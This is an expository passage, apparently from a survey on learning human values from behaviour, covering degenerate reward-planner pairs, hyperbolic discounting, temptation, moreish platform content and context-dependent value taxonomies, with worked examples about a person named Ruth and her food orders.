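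Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn when the behavioural model is unknown too. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p, which they call a planner, is the behavioural model, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the person if

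p(R) = π

where π is her policy. They make the task as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows π in full and can predict what she would do in every situation.

Even then, every reward function fits. For any R, we can define a planner that produces π no matter which reward function goes in, so that p(R) = π. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann admit, and the planner is absurd. Most of their paper is about whether an observer has any grounds for rejecting such planners. They focus on three degenerate pairs, each of which fits any policy whatsoever:

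- **Indifferent.** The reward is 0 for everything, and the planner produces π regardless. The person wants nothing.
- **Greedy.** The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does.
- **Anti-greedy.** The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The person hates everything she does and always chooses the worst option.

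Suppose Ruth orders fries at 11.40 one night, although salad is on the menu. The degenerate pairs explain her order just as well as the two explanations most people would consider.

| Behavioural model | Ruth's rewards | What the app should do |
|---|---|---|
| She gives in to temptation when she is tired | Salad above fries | Make the salad easier to find |
| She picks what she wants most at the time | Fries above salad at night | Show the fries first |
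| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy | 1 for fries at 11.40 p.m., 0 for other food | Show the fries first |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for fries at 11.40 p.m., 0 for other food | Keep the fries away from her |

Another two years of orders, or watching her in a new city, would not show which explanation is right, because each explanation also covers everything else she does, including ordering salads at noon. Her regret the next morning would not show it either if the app treats regret as more behaviour. For example, if she writes to a friend that she wishes she had ordered the salad, the greedy pair includes a reward of 1 for writing that message.

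### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this works here. They measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A program for any pair (p, R) that fits the person becomes a program for π once we add an instruction to apply p to R. No fitting pair can therefore have a program much shorter than the shortest program for π. A few extra lines also turn a program for π into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for example, needs only a rule that gives a reward of 1 when an action matches π and an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. The shortest programs for the degenerate pairs are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible for any fitting pair.

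The shortest description of Ruth's behaviour might contain her real values and biases, since they produced the behaviour. Even then, the greedy pair is only a few lines longer, because it can use the same description to compute what she would do and label the result as what she wants.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse. For any pair (p, R), we can flip the sign of every reward and add a step to the planner that flips it back. The new pair produces the same behaviour and is barely longer. For example, if the original pair describes someone who values her health but sometimes lapses, the new pair describes someone who wants to be ill but usually acts in ways that keep her healthy.

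Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to include that difference. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake. People from different cultures judge this differently, and one person may change her mind about it.

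Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step only as a conjecture, but the argument depends on it, because an observer who strictly preferred shorter programs would still choose the sensible pair if it were the shortest by even a few lines. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short, but only if they already knew which pair was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and found that degenerate pairs still score well.

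The practical cost is regret, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the chosen one earns. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. Whatever policy a system follows on someone's behalf, there is a reward function for which

regret of that policy ≥ ½ × the largest regret possible under any policy and any reward function

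Suppose the app has to choose fries or salad for Ruth's dinner, and her rewards lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, from serving a meal worth −1 when the other was worth 1. Always serving salad could lead to a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the average regret to at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less than that, even if it uses her whole order history.

This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function. An observer with good reason to think some of them unlikely can expect to do much better, but those reasons must come from something other than behaviour.

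### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, or assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational. They point out that people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so people must already share some such assumptions.

One possible assumption is noisy rationality, which means that Ruth picks better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the anti-greedy pair. It also rules out the indifferent pair, since a noisily rational person with no preferences would choose every option equally often. But it doesn't rule out the greedy pair, because someone who wants to do exactly what she does is perfectly rational.

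To exclude the greedy pair, the observer has to restrict the rewards as well, for example by letting them depend on taste, price and healthiness but not on the hour. Ruth's salads at noon and fries at night then can't both reflect her values, so the observer has to treat at least some of the orders as errors. But this restriction brings back the assumption of fixed values. If Ruth does care more about pleasure at night, it excludes the true explanation along with the absurd one. The more freely an observer lets values vary, the harder it is to rule out a reward function that merely lists what the person did.

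An observer could instead assume that a person's calm judgement overrides what she does when tired. Ruth's regret would then be evidence that the fries were a lapse. Someone who thinks people can be too hard on themselves the next morning would reject this assumption, and no record of Ruth's orders could show who is right.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision can help us infer what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and trust her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, because of his confidence, that he will win. These opposite reward functions lead to the same action. If we could observe her thoughts and saw her working out the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wants the money. We would still have to assume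 that we had correctly identified her thinking as a calculation of the odds.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. They learned the behavioural model and the rewards in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that they ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any behavioural model of people will ever be free of error, and consider it more useful to find out which errors in the model lead to large errors in the rewards.

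### Mistakes as a result of limited thinking

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes a more principled assumption, resource rationality: many apparent mistakes come from people making sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. The observer starts with a prior that favours behavioural models requiring less computation and simpler mental representations, rather than with a list of known biases, which might leave out important ones.

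This gives the observer a reason to reject the anti-greedy pair, since limited thinking can explain why someone falls short of her goals but not why she reliably achieves the opposite. It also gives more weight to decisions the person thought about for longer. Suppose Ruth compares dishes for several minutes at lunch but taps "reorder" within seconds at night, so the observer sets β to 1 for lunches and 0.2 for late-night orders. In the earlier Bayesian example, one salad at lunch would then count as much as five late-night portions of fries.

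The result depends on correctly estimating how much time and effort thinking takes Ruth. She may tap "reorder" quickly because she is too tired to think, or because she knows exactly what she wants. Temptation is also a difficult case, because a person can deliberate at length about a cake and still regret eating it. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this approach extremely difficult to put into practice. They also objected that explaining biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself says only that resource rationality "may avoid" the problem. The approach narrows down the possible explanations, but nobody has proved that it leaves just one.

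### When irrational behaviour is more informative

If an observer has the right model of someone's biases, those biases can help the observer learn what the person values. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small, randomly generated environments. They gave a Bayesian observer the correct model of each bias. With enough data, the observer learned more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones for seven of the eight biases, at one or more strengths of each. The exception was the bias that modelled how people perceive gains and losses.

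This happens because rational people with different goals often do the same thing. Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four, so the observer gave the true reward function a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the observer's probability for the true reward function rose to about 50%.

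The advantage disappears if the model is wrong. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one simulation, a person walked to a nearby reward because she didn't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. The observer inferred that the bigger reward was worth little more to her. In many cases, though, an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

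These results don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the observer received the behavioural model in advance, and behaviour can't supply that model. They do show how much a good model helps when researchers can get one from another source, such as experiments on self-control. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can observe a real person's reward function directly. Any method of estimating it to check their inferences would also have relied on assumptions about that person's biases.

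## Behaviour that departs from a person's values for a time

When a person temporarily compromises on their values, an observer has to know why in order to correct for it. Temptation, tiredness, lack of money and a deliberate plan can all lead to the same takeaway order, but each requires a different correction.

### Four causes of short-term compromise

Temptation makes an option more attractive because it is close at hand. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that restocks itself by tracking what its owner eats. The owner can't leave Doritos alone when they are in front of him, so he used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that he finishes every bag, so it orders bigger ones, and then more of them. Its predictions are accurate, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

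Bodily states such as hunger and fatigue change what a person wants, or how well she chooses. In the noisy-rationality formula, hunger temporarily raises the reward for food, while tiredness lowers β. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start, although their knowledge is the same. An observer could allow for this by recording how long each radiologist had been working, but Kleinberg et al. knew of no medical algorithm that took fatigue into account.

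Outside pressure and scarcity change a person's options or the downsides of those options. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, gives the extreme case of someone who acts against her values at gunpoint, and calls this "pretend" change. Ruth's night shifts are a mild version, and if the observer's model includes the extra effort of cooking, her month of takeaways fits the values she had before. Scarcity can also leave so few options that the observer learns almost nothing from a choice. If Ruth can afford only the cheapest dish, the observer can't tell from her order whether she cares more about health or taste.

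People also make deliberate trade-offs. Ruth might decide to live on takeaways for two weeks to finish her dissertation, and approve of the decision before, during and after. An observer would be mistaken only if they expected her to keep living on takeaways afterwards.

People make exceptions even to values they call absolute. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. In 57% of their answers, the students said that no benefit could justify the action. Baron and Leshner then asked them to think of benefits that might, and the students changed roughly a tenth of those answers. In later experiments, people were also less likely to treat a value as absolute when the harm was small or improbable. A minor breach of a value that someone calls absolute may therefore be an exception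 they accept rather than a lapse or a change of values.

### Two accounts of temptation

Philosophers disagree about what happens when a person gives in to temptation. Her evaluation may stay the same while she fails to act on it. For example, Ruth may think at 11.40 p.m. that salad would be better and order fries anyway. Or her evaluation may change for a few minutes, so that she thinks fries would be better just this once, while still thinking that a year of eating well is better than a year of eating badly.

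The difference affects how an observer could learn what Ruth values. If she is failing to act on a stable evaluation, the app could learn that evaluation by asking her as she orders. If her evaluation has shifted, she will sincerely answer that she wants fries, so the app would have to ask at another time.

On both accounts, Ruth's values haven't changed, because she still considers health important across many situations. Baron and Leshner would agree, since they use the word "value" for what people endorse on reflection, not for mere desires. But if her evaluation shifts, the observer has to assume that her view at noon counts for more than her view at midnight.

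The formal models differ in the same way. Models of time inconsistency let a person's ranking change as a reward gets closer. Other models divide the person into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and keep the reflective part's ranking fixed.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Hyperbolic discounting can explain the earlier pair of apple choices, which no single exponential rate fits. It gives a reward that arrives after a delay of t the weight

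d(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k = 2, two apples tomorrow are worth 0.67 of an apple today, so she takes the one. An apple in 50 days is worth 0.0099 and two apples in 51 days are worth 0.0194, so there she prefers to wait. One more day of delay cuts the weight of an immediate reward by two-thirds, but cuts the weight of a reward 50 days away by only about 2%.

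Skalse and Abate, in their paper on non-exponential discounting, cite extensive research suggesting that this curve describes people better than the exponential one. They also cite the economist Robert Strotz's 1955 proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

Economists often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, an approximation that David Laibson introduced. It discounts exponentially but also multiplies every reward that isn't immediate by an extra factor, say 0.4. Two apples tomorrow are then worth at most 0.8 of an apple today. The extra factor doesn't affect a choice between apples on day 50 and day 51, because it applies to both. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), the approximation is easier to analyse, and it implies that people who foresee their own impatience still save less than exponential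 discounters do.

### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate give an example in which a person can either go home or buy a gym membership. If she buys it, she can then exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she later enjoys the benefits. Buying is worth −1 to her, exercising −16, the benefits 30 and going home 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth

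−1 + (−16)/2 + 30/3 = +1

Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

She therefore prefers exercising to going home when she makes the plan, but prefers going home when the time comes. Her preference reverses because moving one step closer adds 8 to the weighted cost of exercise and only 5 to the weighted benefits. What she does depends on how she handles this reversal.

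A naive person buys a gym membership because she expects to exercise, but then goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, which makes buying worth −1, so she doesn't buy. A resolute person sticks to her original ranking, so she buys the membership and exercises.

All three have the same rewards, but an observer who assumes that people discount consistently would draw different conclusions about them.

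| Person | What she does | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys, then goes home | She likes buying memberships |
| Sophisticated | Goes straight home | A membership isn't worth the cost and effort to her |
| Resolute | Buys, then exercises | The benefits are worth the cost and effort to her |

The conclusion about the naive person is the strangest, but the observer can't avoid it. If going home is worth 0 with or without a membership, then buying one and going home earns R(buy), while going straight home earns 0. A consistent optimiser would buy only if R(buy) were at least 0, and would strictly prefer to buy only if it were positive. Changing the discount factor makes no difference, because the purchase comes first and its reward isn't discounted. The observer therefore has to conclude that she enjoys, or at least doesn't mind, a cost of 1, and an app that relied on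 this conclusion would offer her more memberships.

If people choose noisily, with β = 1, the naive person buys a membership 73% of the time and the sophisticated person 27% of the time. Once they are members, both exercise 27% of the time, so how often members exercise doesn't show whether they foresaw their own behaviour.

### What tempted behaviour leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that if an observer knows that a person is naive and knows exactly how she discounts future rewards, her noisy choices determine her rewards up to a version of potential shaping. They prove the same for sophisticated people. The remaining ambiguity can leave open what a person would do if she were free of temptation.

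The gym shows how. Both women below are naive, discount hyperbolically with k = 1 and get 0 from going home.

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits | What she does | What she would do with consistent discounting (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buys 73% of the time, then exercises 27% of the time | Buy and exercise |
| Likes joining but not exercising | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buys 73% of the time, then exercises 27% of the time | Buy and go home |

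To each woman, buying seems 1 unit better than going home and exercising later seems 1 unit worse, so they behave identically. Someone who wanted to help should encourage the woman who wants to be fit and leave the other alone, but could not tell them apart by observing any number of visits to this gym.

Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. If two ways of discounting give different weights to a reward one step away, then for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under one way of discounting but different behaviour under the other. This holds in nearly every environment that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. If the two ways of discounting differ only at longer delays, the problem still arises in at least one environment.

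These theorems show that watching someone give in to temptation in a single environment doesn't provide enough information to infer her rewards and then calculate what she would do without the temptation. This is true even if the observer has the right model of temptation and watches indefinitely. The theorems don't show how much the answers consistent with her behaviour differ, though, and in some cases the difference may be too small to matter.

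In practice, the observer also has to find out how the person discounts future rewards. Rawat and Rust report that economists often assume a discount factor. Economists have shown that they can infer it instead if they restrict what the rewards can be. The observer can also infer both the rewards and the discount factors from the behaviour of people who plan over different lengths of time.

### The donut store and the vegetarian cafe

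A Bayesian observer can still work out which explanations are more plausible. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applies this approach to people who walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would probably have gone to another branch of the store that was closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut store and eats at the cafe.

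Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so donuts can be tempting up close without being the best meal overall. The observer considers many combinations of rewards, beliefs about which restaurants are open, steepness of hyperbolic discounting and amounts of noise. It also considers whether the person is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. It then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each combination, given the route.

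The observer concludes that Alice is either naive or choosing very erratically. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe to the donut store strongly enough to set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts.

Beth's detour could mean that she foresaw the temptation. If her route also passes a closed noodle shop, she may have gone there first because she thought it was open. The observer keeps both explanations because one walk isn't enough to rule out either.

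Evans and colleagues then tested whether people reason the same way. In their first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's route after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

In the second experiment, people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, some thought Alice didn't know about the closer donut store, or liked the other one better. The observer and the participants agreed on the three most likely explanations for each route. People therefore favoured temptation as an explanation when they already had reason to think the person wanted something else, and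 otherwise chose simpler ones.

The third experiment tested whether people would attribute a more frequent choice to temptation rather than preference. Fifty people saw someone choose the donut store on two trips and the cafe on one, after a detour like Beth's. The observer gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise. Of the participants, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe (95% confidence interval: 47% to 61%). Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but the interval includes an even split.

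The experiments show that the observer's reasoning resembles human reasoning. They do not show that either is correct, because Alice and Beth are fictional and have no real preferences to check against. The participants may also have relied on a common belief that people want to eat vegetables and are tempted by donuts. An observer that copied this belief would misjudge someone who really prefers donuts.

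### People who stay longer than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply the idea of a divided person to online platforms. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. They assume that the platform's only aim is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading users' behaviour rather than from greed.

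In the model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. After each item, there is a probability p that an impulse carries her straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. If no impulse takes over, her reflective side decides whether to stay. She gets an average value of v from each item until she has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. Every item also costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. The expected net value of a visit is

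(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

and the expected number of items she looks at is

1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the items she wants to see, and the part with p covers those she looks at after she has had enough. Her reflective side decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected net value is negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, more moreish content has these effects:

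| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | None, because she stays away | 0 |

A platform that judged its success by visit length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. It also could not tell harmful changes from helpful ones. If it instead made its content interesting for longer, with q = 0.8 and p = 0, she would also look at five items per visit, but the visit would be worth 10 to her rather than 1.

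Moreish content isn't always bad, because what appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If the value v of each item rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 3 + p, the user is best off at p = 0.29, though visits keep getting longer until p reaches 0.85. Long visits can also be a bad sign when impulse plays no part, as when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

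The model leaves out habit formation and assumes the user can predict how much she will enjoy a visit. It also treats her reflective side's preferences as her real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. generalise from such cases. They call a task an inversion problem if its goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so that the state has to be inferred from behaviour. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they conclude that more behavioural data alone won't solve these problems.

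An audit of Facebook provides a real example. For White users in the United States, the main feed's algorithm ranked posts by Black friends lower, and for Black users it ranked posts by White friends lower. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. When researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, they valued both groups' posts about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, which people use more deliberately, didn't show the same bias. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The feed's algorithm had apparently learned from people's quick reactions, which differed from what they wanted on reflection.

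### Evidence that a departure is temporary

If behaviour alone can't distinguish a lapse from a change of values, an observer needs other evidence. One useful kind is a commitment device, an arrangement a person makes in advance to restrict her own later choices, such as buying Doritos in small bags. Someone whose ranking of the options never changes gains nothing from such a restriction, so a person who takes the trouble to set one up probably expects to be tempted.

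A commitment device could also distinguish the two gym members. Suppose the gym offers a contract that charges a member 2 for going home without exercising. Either woman would exercise under this contract, since exercising is worth −1 to her once she has joined. Before joining, the woman who wants to be fit values the contract at 1. If she were sophisticated, she would sign it, although she would refuse an ordinary membership. If she is naive, she expects to exercise anyway, so the two contracts look equally good to her and a small discount would persuade her to take the stricter one. The woman who only likes joining values the strict contract at 0.5 and the ordinary one at 1, so she needs a bigger discount. Distinguishing the women this way doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, because the penalty changes the consequences of going home and so creates a new environment.

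Refusing a commitment device is weaker evidence, since naive people see no need for one. Platforms can learn from all users by inserting reminders to take a break. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a reminder has little effect on people who still want to watch, but gives those who are continuing on impulse a chance to leave. If many users leave straight after a reminder, the content is probably very moreish. Two other warning signs are that more users choose to add reminders as the platform gets better at holding their attention, and that visits get longer while fewer people come back.

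Regret gives more direct evidence. If a user says she wanted to look at two items but looked at five, the number of extra items, three, equals p / (1 − p) in the model, so p is 0.75. But a platform shouldn't simply minimise this regret, because someone who never visits has none. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking users to rate their visits. If ratings rise with the length of a visit and then fall, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

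What people regret can help distinguish a lapse from a change in values. Baron and Leshner note that someone who realises she has violated a value may regret the action instead of revising the value. Ruth will regret last night's fries if she still values her health. If she has come to care about animals, she is more likely to regret the burgers she enjoyed two years ago than to regret giving them up.

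Asking everyone about their regrets would be expensive, so Kleinberg et al. propose surveying a small group and applying the results to similar people. A survey might find that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes regret it much less. The method works only if the people surveyed resemble those the results are applied to, and it would be wrong about a 50-year-old who doesn't regret it.

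When outside pressure affects a person's behaviour, the most informative evidence of her values is what she does once the pressure ends. If Ruth goes back to cooking when her night shifts finish, the takeaways were a compromise. If she keeps ordering them, she may have formed a habit, or the shifts may have changed what she values. Ammann requires a genuine value change to show in a person's practical reasoning as well as her behaviour. Ruth's continued orders would therefore be stronger evidence of a change if she also began to plan her evenings around not cooking and no longer thought home-made food was worth making time for.

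Some pressures last for years, as poverty often does, so an observer may never see what the person would do without them. A temporary easing of the pressure can help show this. If Ruth buys fresh vegetables whenever she has a little extra money, her usual cheap meals probably reflect her budget more than her values. Temptations rarely end by themselves either, but researchers can remove them for a while. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier, which suggests that they valued it less than their heavy use implied.

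A deliberate trade-off often has an end date that the observer can check. If Ruth said she would start cooking again after her dissertation, and does, her plan explains the takeaways. If she keeps postponing it, she may be like the naive gym member, who sincerely intends to exercise but never does, or she may no longer value cooking as much as she did.

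## Values that depend on context

Hunger and temptation may explain some of the difference between Ruth's lunches and her late-night orders. But suppose she endorses both choices. At either hour, she would say that she wants something light before an afternoon's work and fries when the work is over. The observer then needs a model in which the same person values salad more at noon and fries more at midnight, rather than one that corrects for a lapse.

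### Weight, meaning and the menu

People can hold the same values in different contexts but weigh them differently. *What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. *Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?* (2021) compared how the same people rated values in general and in the context of health apps. Some ranked their values differently for the apps, and others chose completely different ones. The study was preliminary, and the two sets of ratings came from different survey instruments, which may explain part of the difference.

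The meaning of a value can also change with context. Privacy at home mostly means being left alone, while on social media it means controlling who collects and shares information about you. Someone could care about privacy equally in both places and still act quite differently in each.

Choices can also depend on things unrelated to a person's values, such as which other options are on the menu. *Thinking About Values in Prospect and Retrospect* (Huber, Lynch and colleagues, 1997) mentions two such effects, which it credits to consumer research from 1982 and 1989. In the attraction effect, more people choose an option when the menu includes another that is worse than it in every respect. Suppose people are torn between a very healthy salad at £10 and a less healthy curry at £6, and the app adds a salad that is slightly less healthy than the first and costs £11. Hardly anyone orders the new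 salad, but it makes the £10 one look good, so more people order that. In the compromise effect, more people choose an option when it falls between two extremes. If the app instead adds an even healthier salad at £14, the £10 salad becomes the moderate choice, and more people again choose it over the curry.

Noisy rationality can't reproduce either effect. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes, the formula obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the ratio of two options' probabilities stays the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose people split evenly between salad and curry, and 2% take the £11 salad once the app adds it. The formula predicts 49% for each of the original dishes. If the real figures are 60% for the £10 salad and 38% for the curry, fitting the formula gives a utility gap of ln(60/38), or 0.46, in the salad's favour. Adding the £11 salad produced that gap,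 so an app that relied on the estimate would overpredict demand for the £10 salad on menus without the £11 one.

A change of menu is sometimes relevant. The guest who left when a friend offered cocaine with the tea had learned something from the offer. One way to tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones is to see what the person chooses later. Huber and colleagues predict that the influence of the other options will fade once the person no longer has them in mind. If Ruth orders the £10 salad again from a menu without the £11 one, her first order probably reflected a real liking for it.

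### What pooling costs

Pooling equal numbers of Ruth's noon and midnight orders, as in the earlier example, makes her look indifferent between salad and fries. Suppose her log-odds of choosing salad over fries, ln(P / (1 − P)), are +2 at lunch and −2 at night, so that she chooses salad at 88% of lunches and on 12% of nights. The pooled estimate is 0, which is wrong in both settings.

A model that includes the time of day can predict her order correctly 88% of the time, while the pooled model does no better than chance. The pooled model also leads to worse recommendations. At every meal, her preferred dish is worth 2 more to her than the other one. An app that treats her as indifferent might always serve the same dish or pick one at random, and either way she loses an average of 1 per meal.

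The pooled estimate also depends on how often each setting appears in the data. With three lunches for every late-night order, Ruth chooses salad 69% of the time overall, so her pooled log-odds are +0.8. If she then starts taking a packed lunch to work most days and orders only one lunch for every three late-night meals, the estimate drops to −0.8. An observer tracking it would conclude that she no longer preferred salad, although she chooses as before in each setting.

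Adding the time of day as a feature solves this only if Ruth's choice depends on the hour. If she instead orders salad when she eats with colleagues and fries when she eats alone, the hour only roughly indicates whether she has company, and the model will be wrong whenever she has lunch by herself.

### Finding the values that matter in a context

The inference methods described so far start from features that a researcher has chosen. Tzeng and Dignum consider identifying which values are relevant in a given context an open problem, partly because different values can lead to the same behaviour.

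*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides learning people's values into three steps: identifying which values are relevant to a decision, estimating how each person ranks them, and aggregating those rankings. Aggregation produces one combined ranking, or several if people fall into distinct groups.

A mistake at any step can distort the result. In one example, Amber takes part in an online consultation about Covid rules, and her estimated values seem to differ sharply from the group's. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, the estimate may have misread her behaviour, or the combined ranking may be wrong. To find the cause, a software agent asks her why she voted for a particular proposal, since people can often express their values only in concrete situations.

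Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues designed a method called Axies for the identification step. The raw material is a large collection of opinions on one topic. They used 59,461 opinions from people in the Netherlands on lifting Covid restrictions and 3,221 on energy policy in one Dutch municipality, and worked in two stages:

- **Exploration.** Three people work separately. A language model converts each opinion into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar opinions have similar lists. The program shows each person the opinion that is least like those the group has already seen and the values that person has already noted. The reader names any value behind it, adds keywords, and stops when several opinions in a row bring nothing new. This took a little over an hour on average.
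- **Consolidation.** The three people merge their lists. The program shows them the most similar pair of values first, and they decide whether the pair is really one value or two. They then write down the goal that each value expresses. This took just under two hours.

Two separate groups produced lists of values for each topic, energy and Covid, and every value on one list overlapped with at least one on the other. The energy lists included landscape preservation, energy independence and local benefit. The Covid lists included mental health, economic security and belonging to a group.

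Two graduate students with a policy background then rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' views on each value. They did not know which list a value came from. For each topic, they rated the values from that topic's lists well above Schwartz's ten. Seventy-two online workers who labelled opinions with values also agreed with one another more often using the Axies lists than using Schwartz's, although agreement was low with every list. However, the workers found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values. The evidence covers only two topics, and the six people who made the lists were all researchers aged 20 to 35 living in the Netherlands.

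Schwartz lists six features of values, and Axies deliberately drops one of them, that values apply beyond particular situations. By his definition, landscape preservation would hardly count as a value. It may be better to see it as the form that universalism, which includes care for nature, takes in energy policy. The labels partly support this reading. Universalism and self-direction each matched several energy values, but stimulation and tradition matched almost none.

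### One value with several meanings

A value taxonomy relates a general value to its meanings in particular contexts. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) puts the general value at the top, more specific versions below it, and computer-checkable conditions at the bottom. Each entry has an importance from −1 to 1, where −1 means the person opposes it. The importance of a general entry is the average of the entries directly beneath it. Importances change with context, and an entry with an importance of 0 drops out.

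Their example is uHelp, an app through which people ask others in their social network for everyday help, such as lending chairs for a party. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant balanced give and take, because they wanted to discourage members who kept asking for help and never offered any. This definition didn't suit a community that supported older people, who mostly ask for help without volunteering. There, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the single mothers then like this idea and add it to their own definition:

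| What fairness requires | Importance to single mothers | Importance to supporters of older people |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in proportion to offers of help | 0.8 | 0 |
| Requests in proportion to help actually given | 0 | 0 |
| Work spread evenly among volunteers | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The computer scores the fairness of a community's behaviour by multiplying the importance of each condition by how well the behaviour satisfies it, then averaging over the conditions that count. Suppose a community scores 0.5 for keeping requests in proportion to offers and 0.9 for spreading the work. Its fairness is (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) / 2, or about 0.52, by the single mothers' standard, and 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, by the other group's.

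Checkable conditions are easy to get wrong. Osman and d'Inverno's formula for balanced give and take divides a member's requests by their offers and scores larger results higher. Members therefore score higher by asking for more and offering less, which is the opposite of what the single mothers wanted.

People write these taxonomies by hand, and learning one from behaviour would be much harder. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, simplify the problem by assuming that everyone shares one meaning of each value and that only the weights depend on context:

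score(option, context) = Σ weight of value v in that context × how well the option serves v

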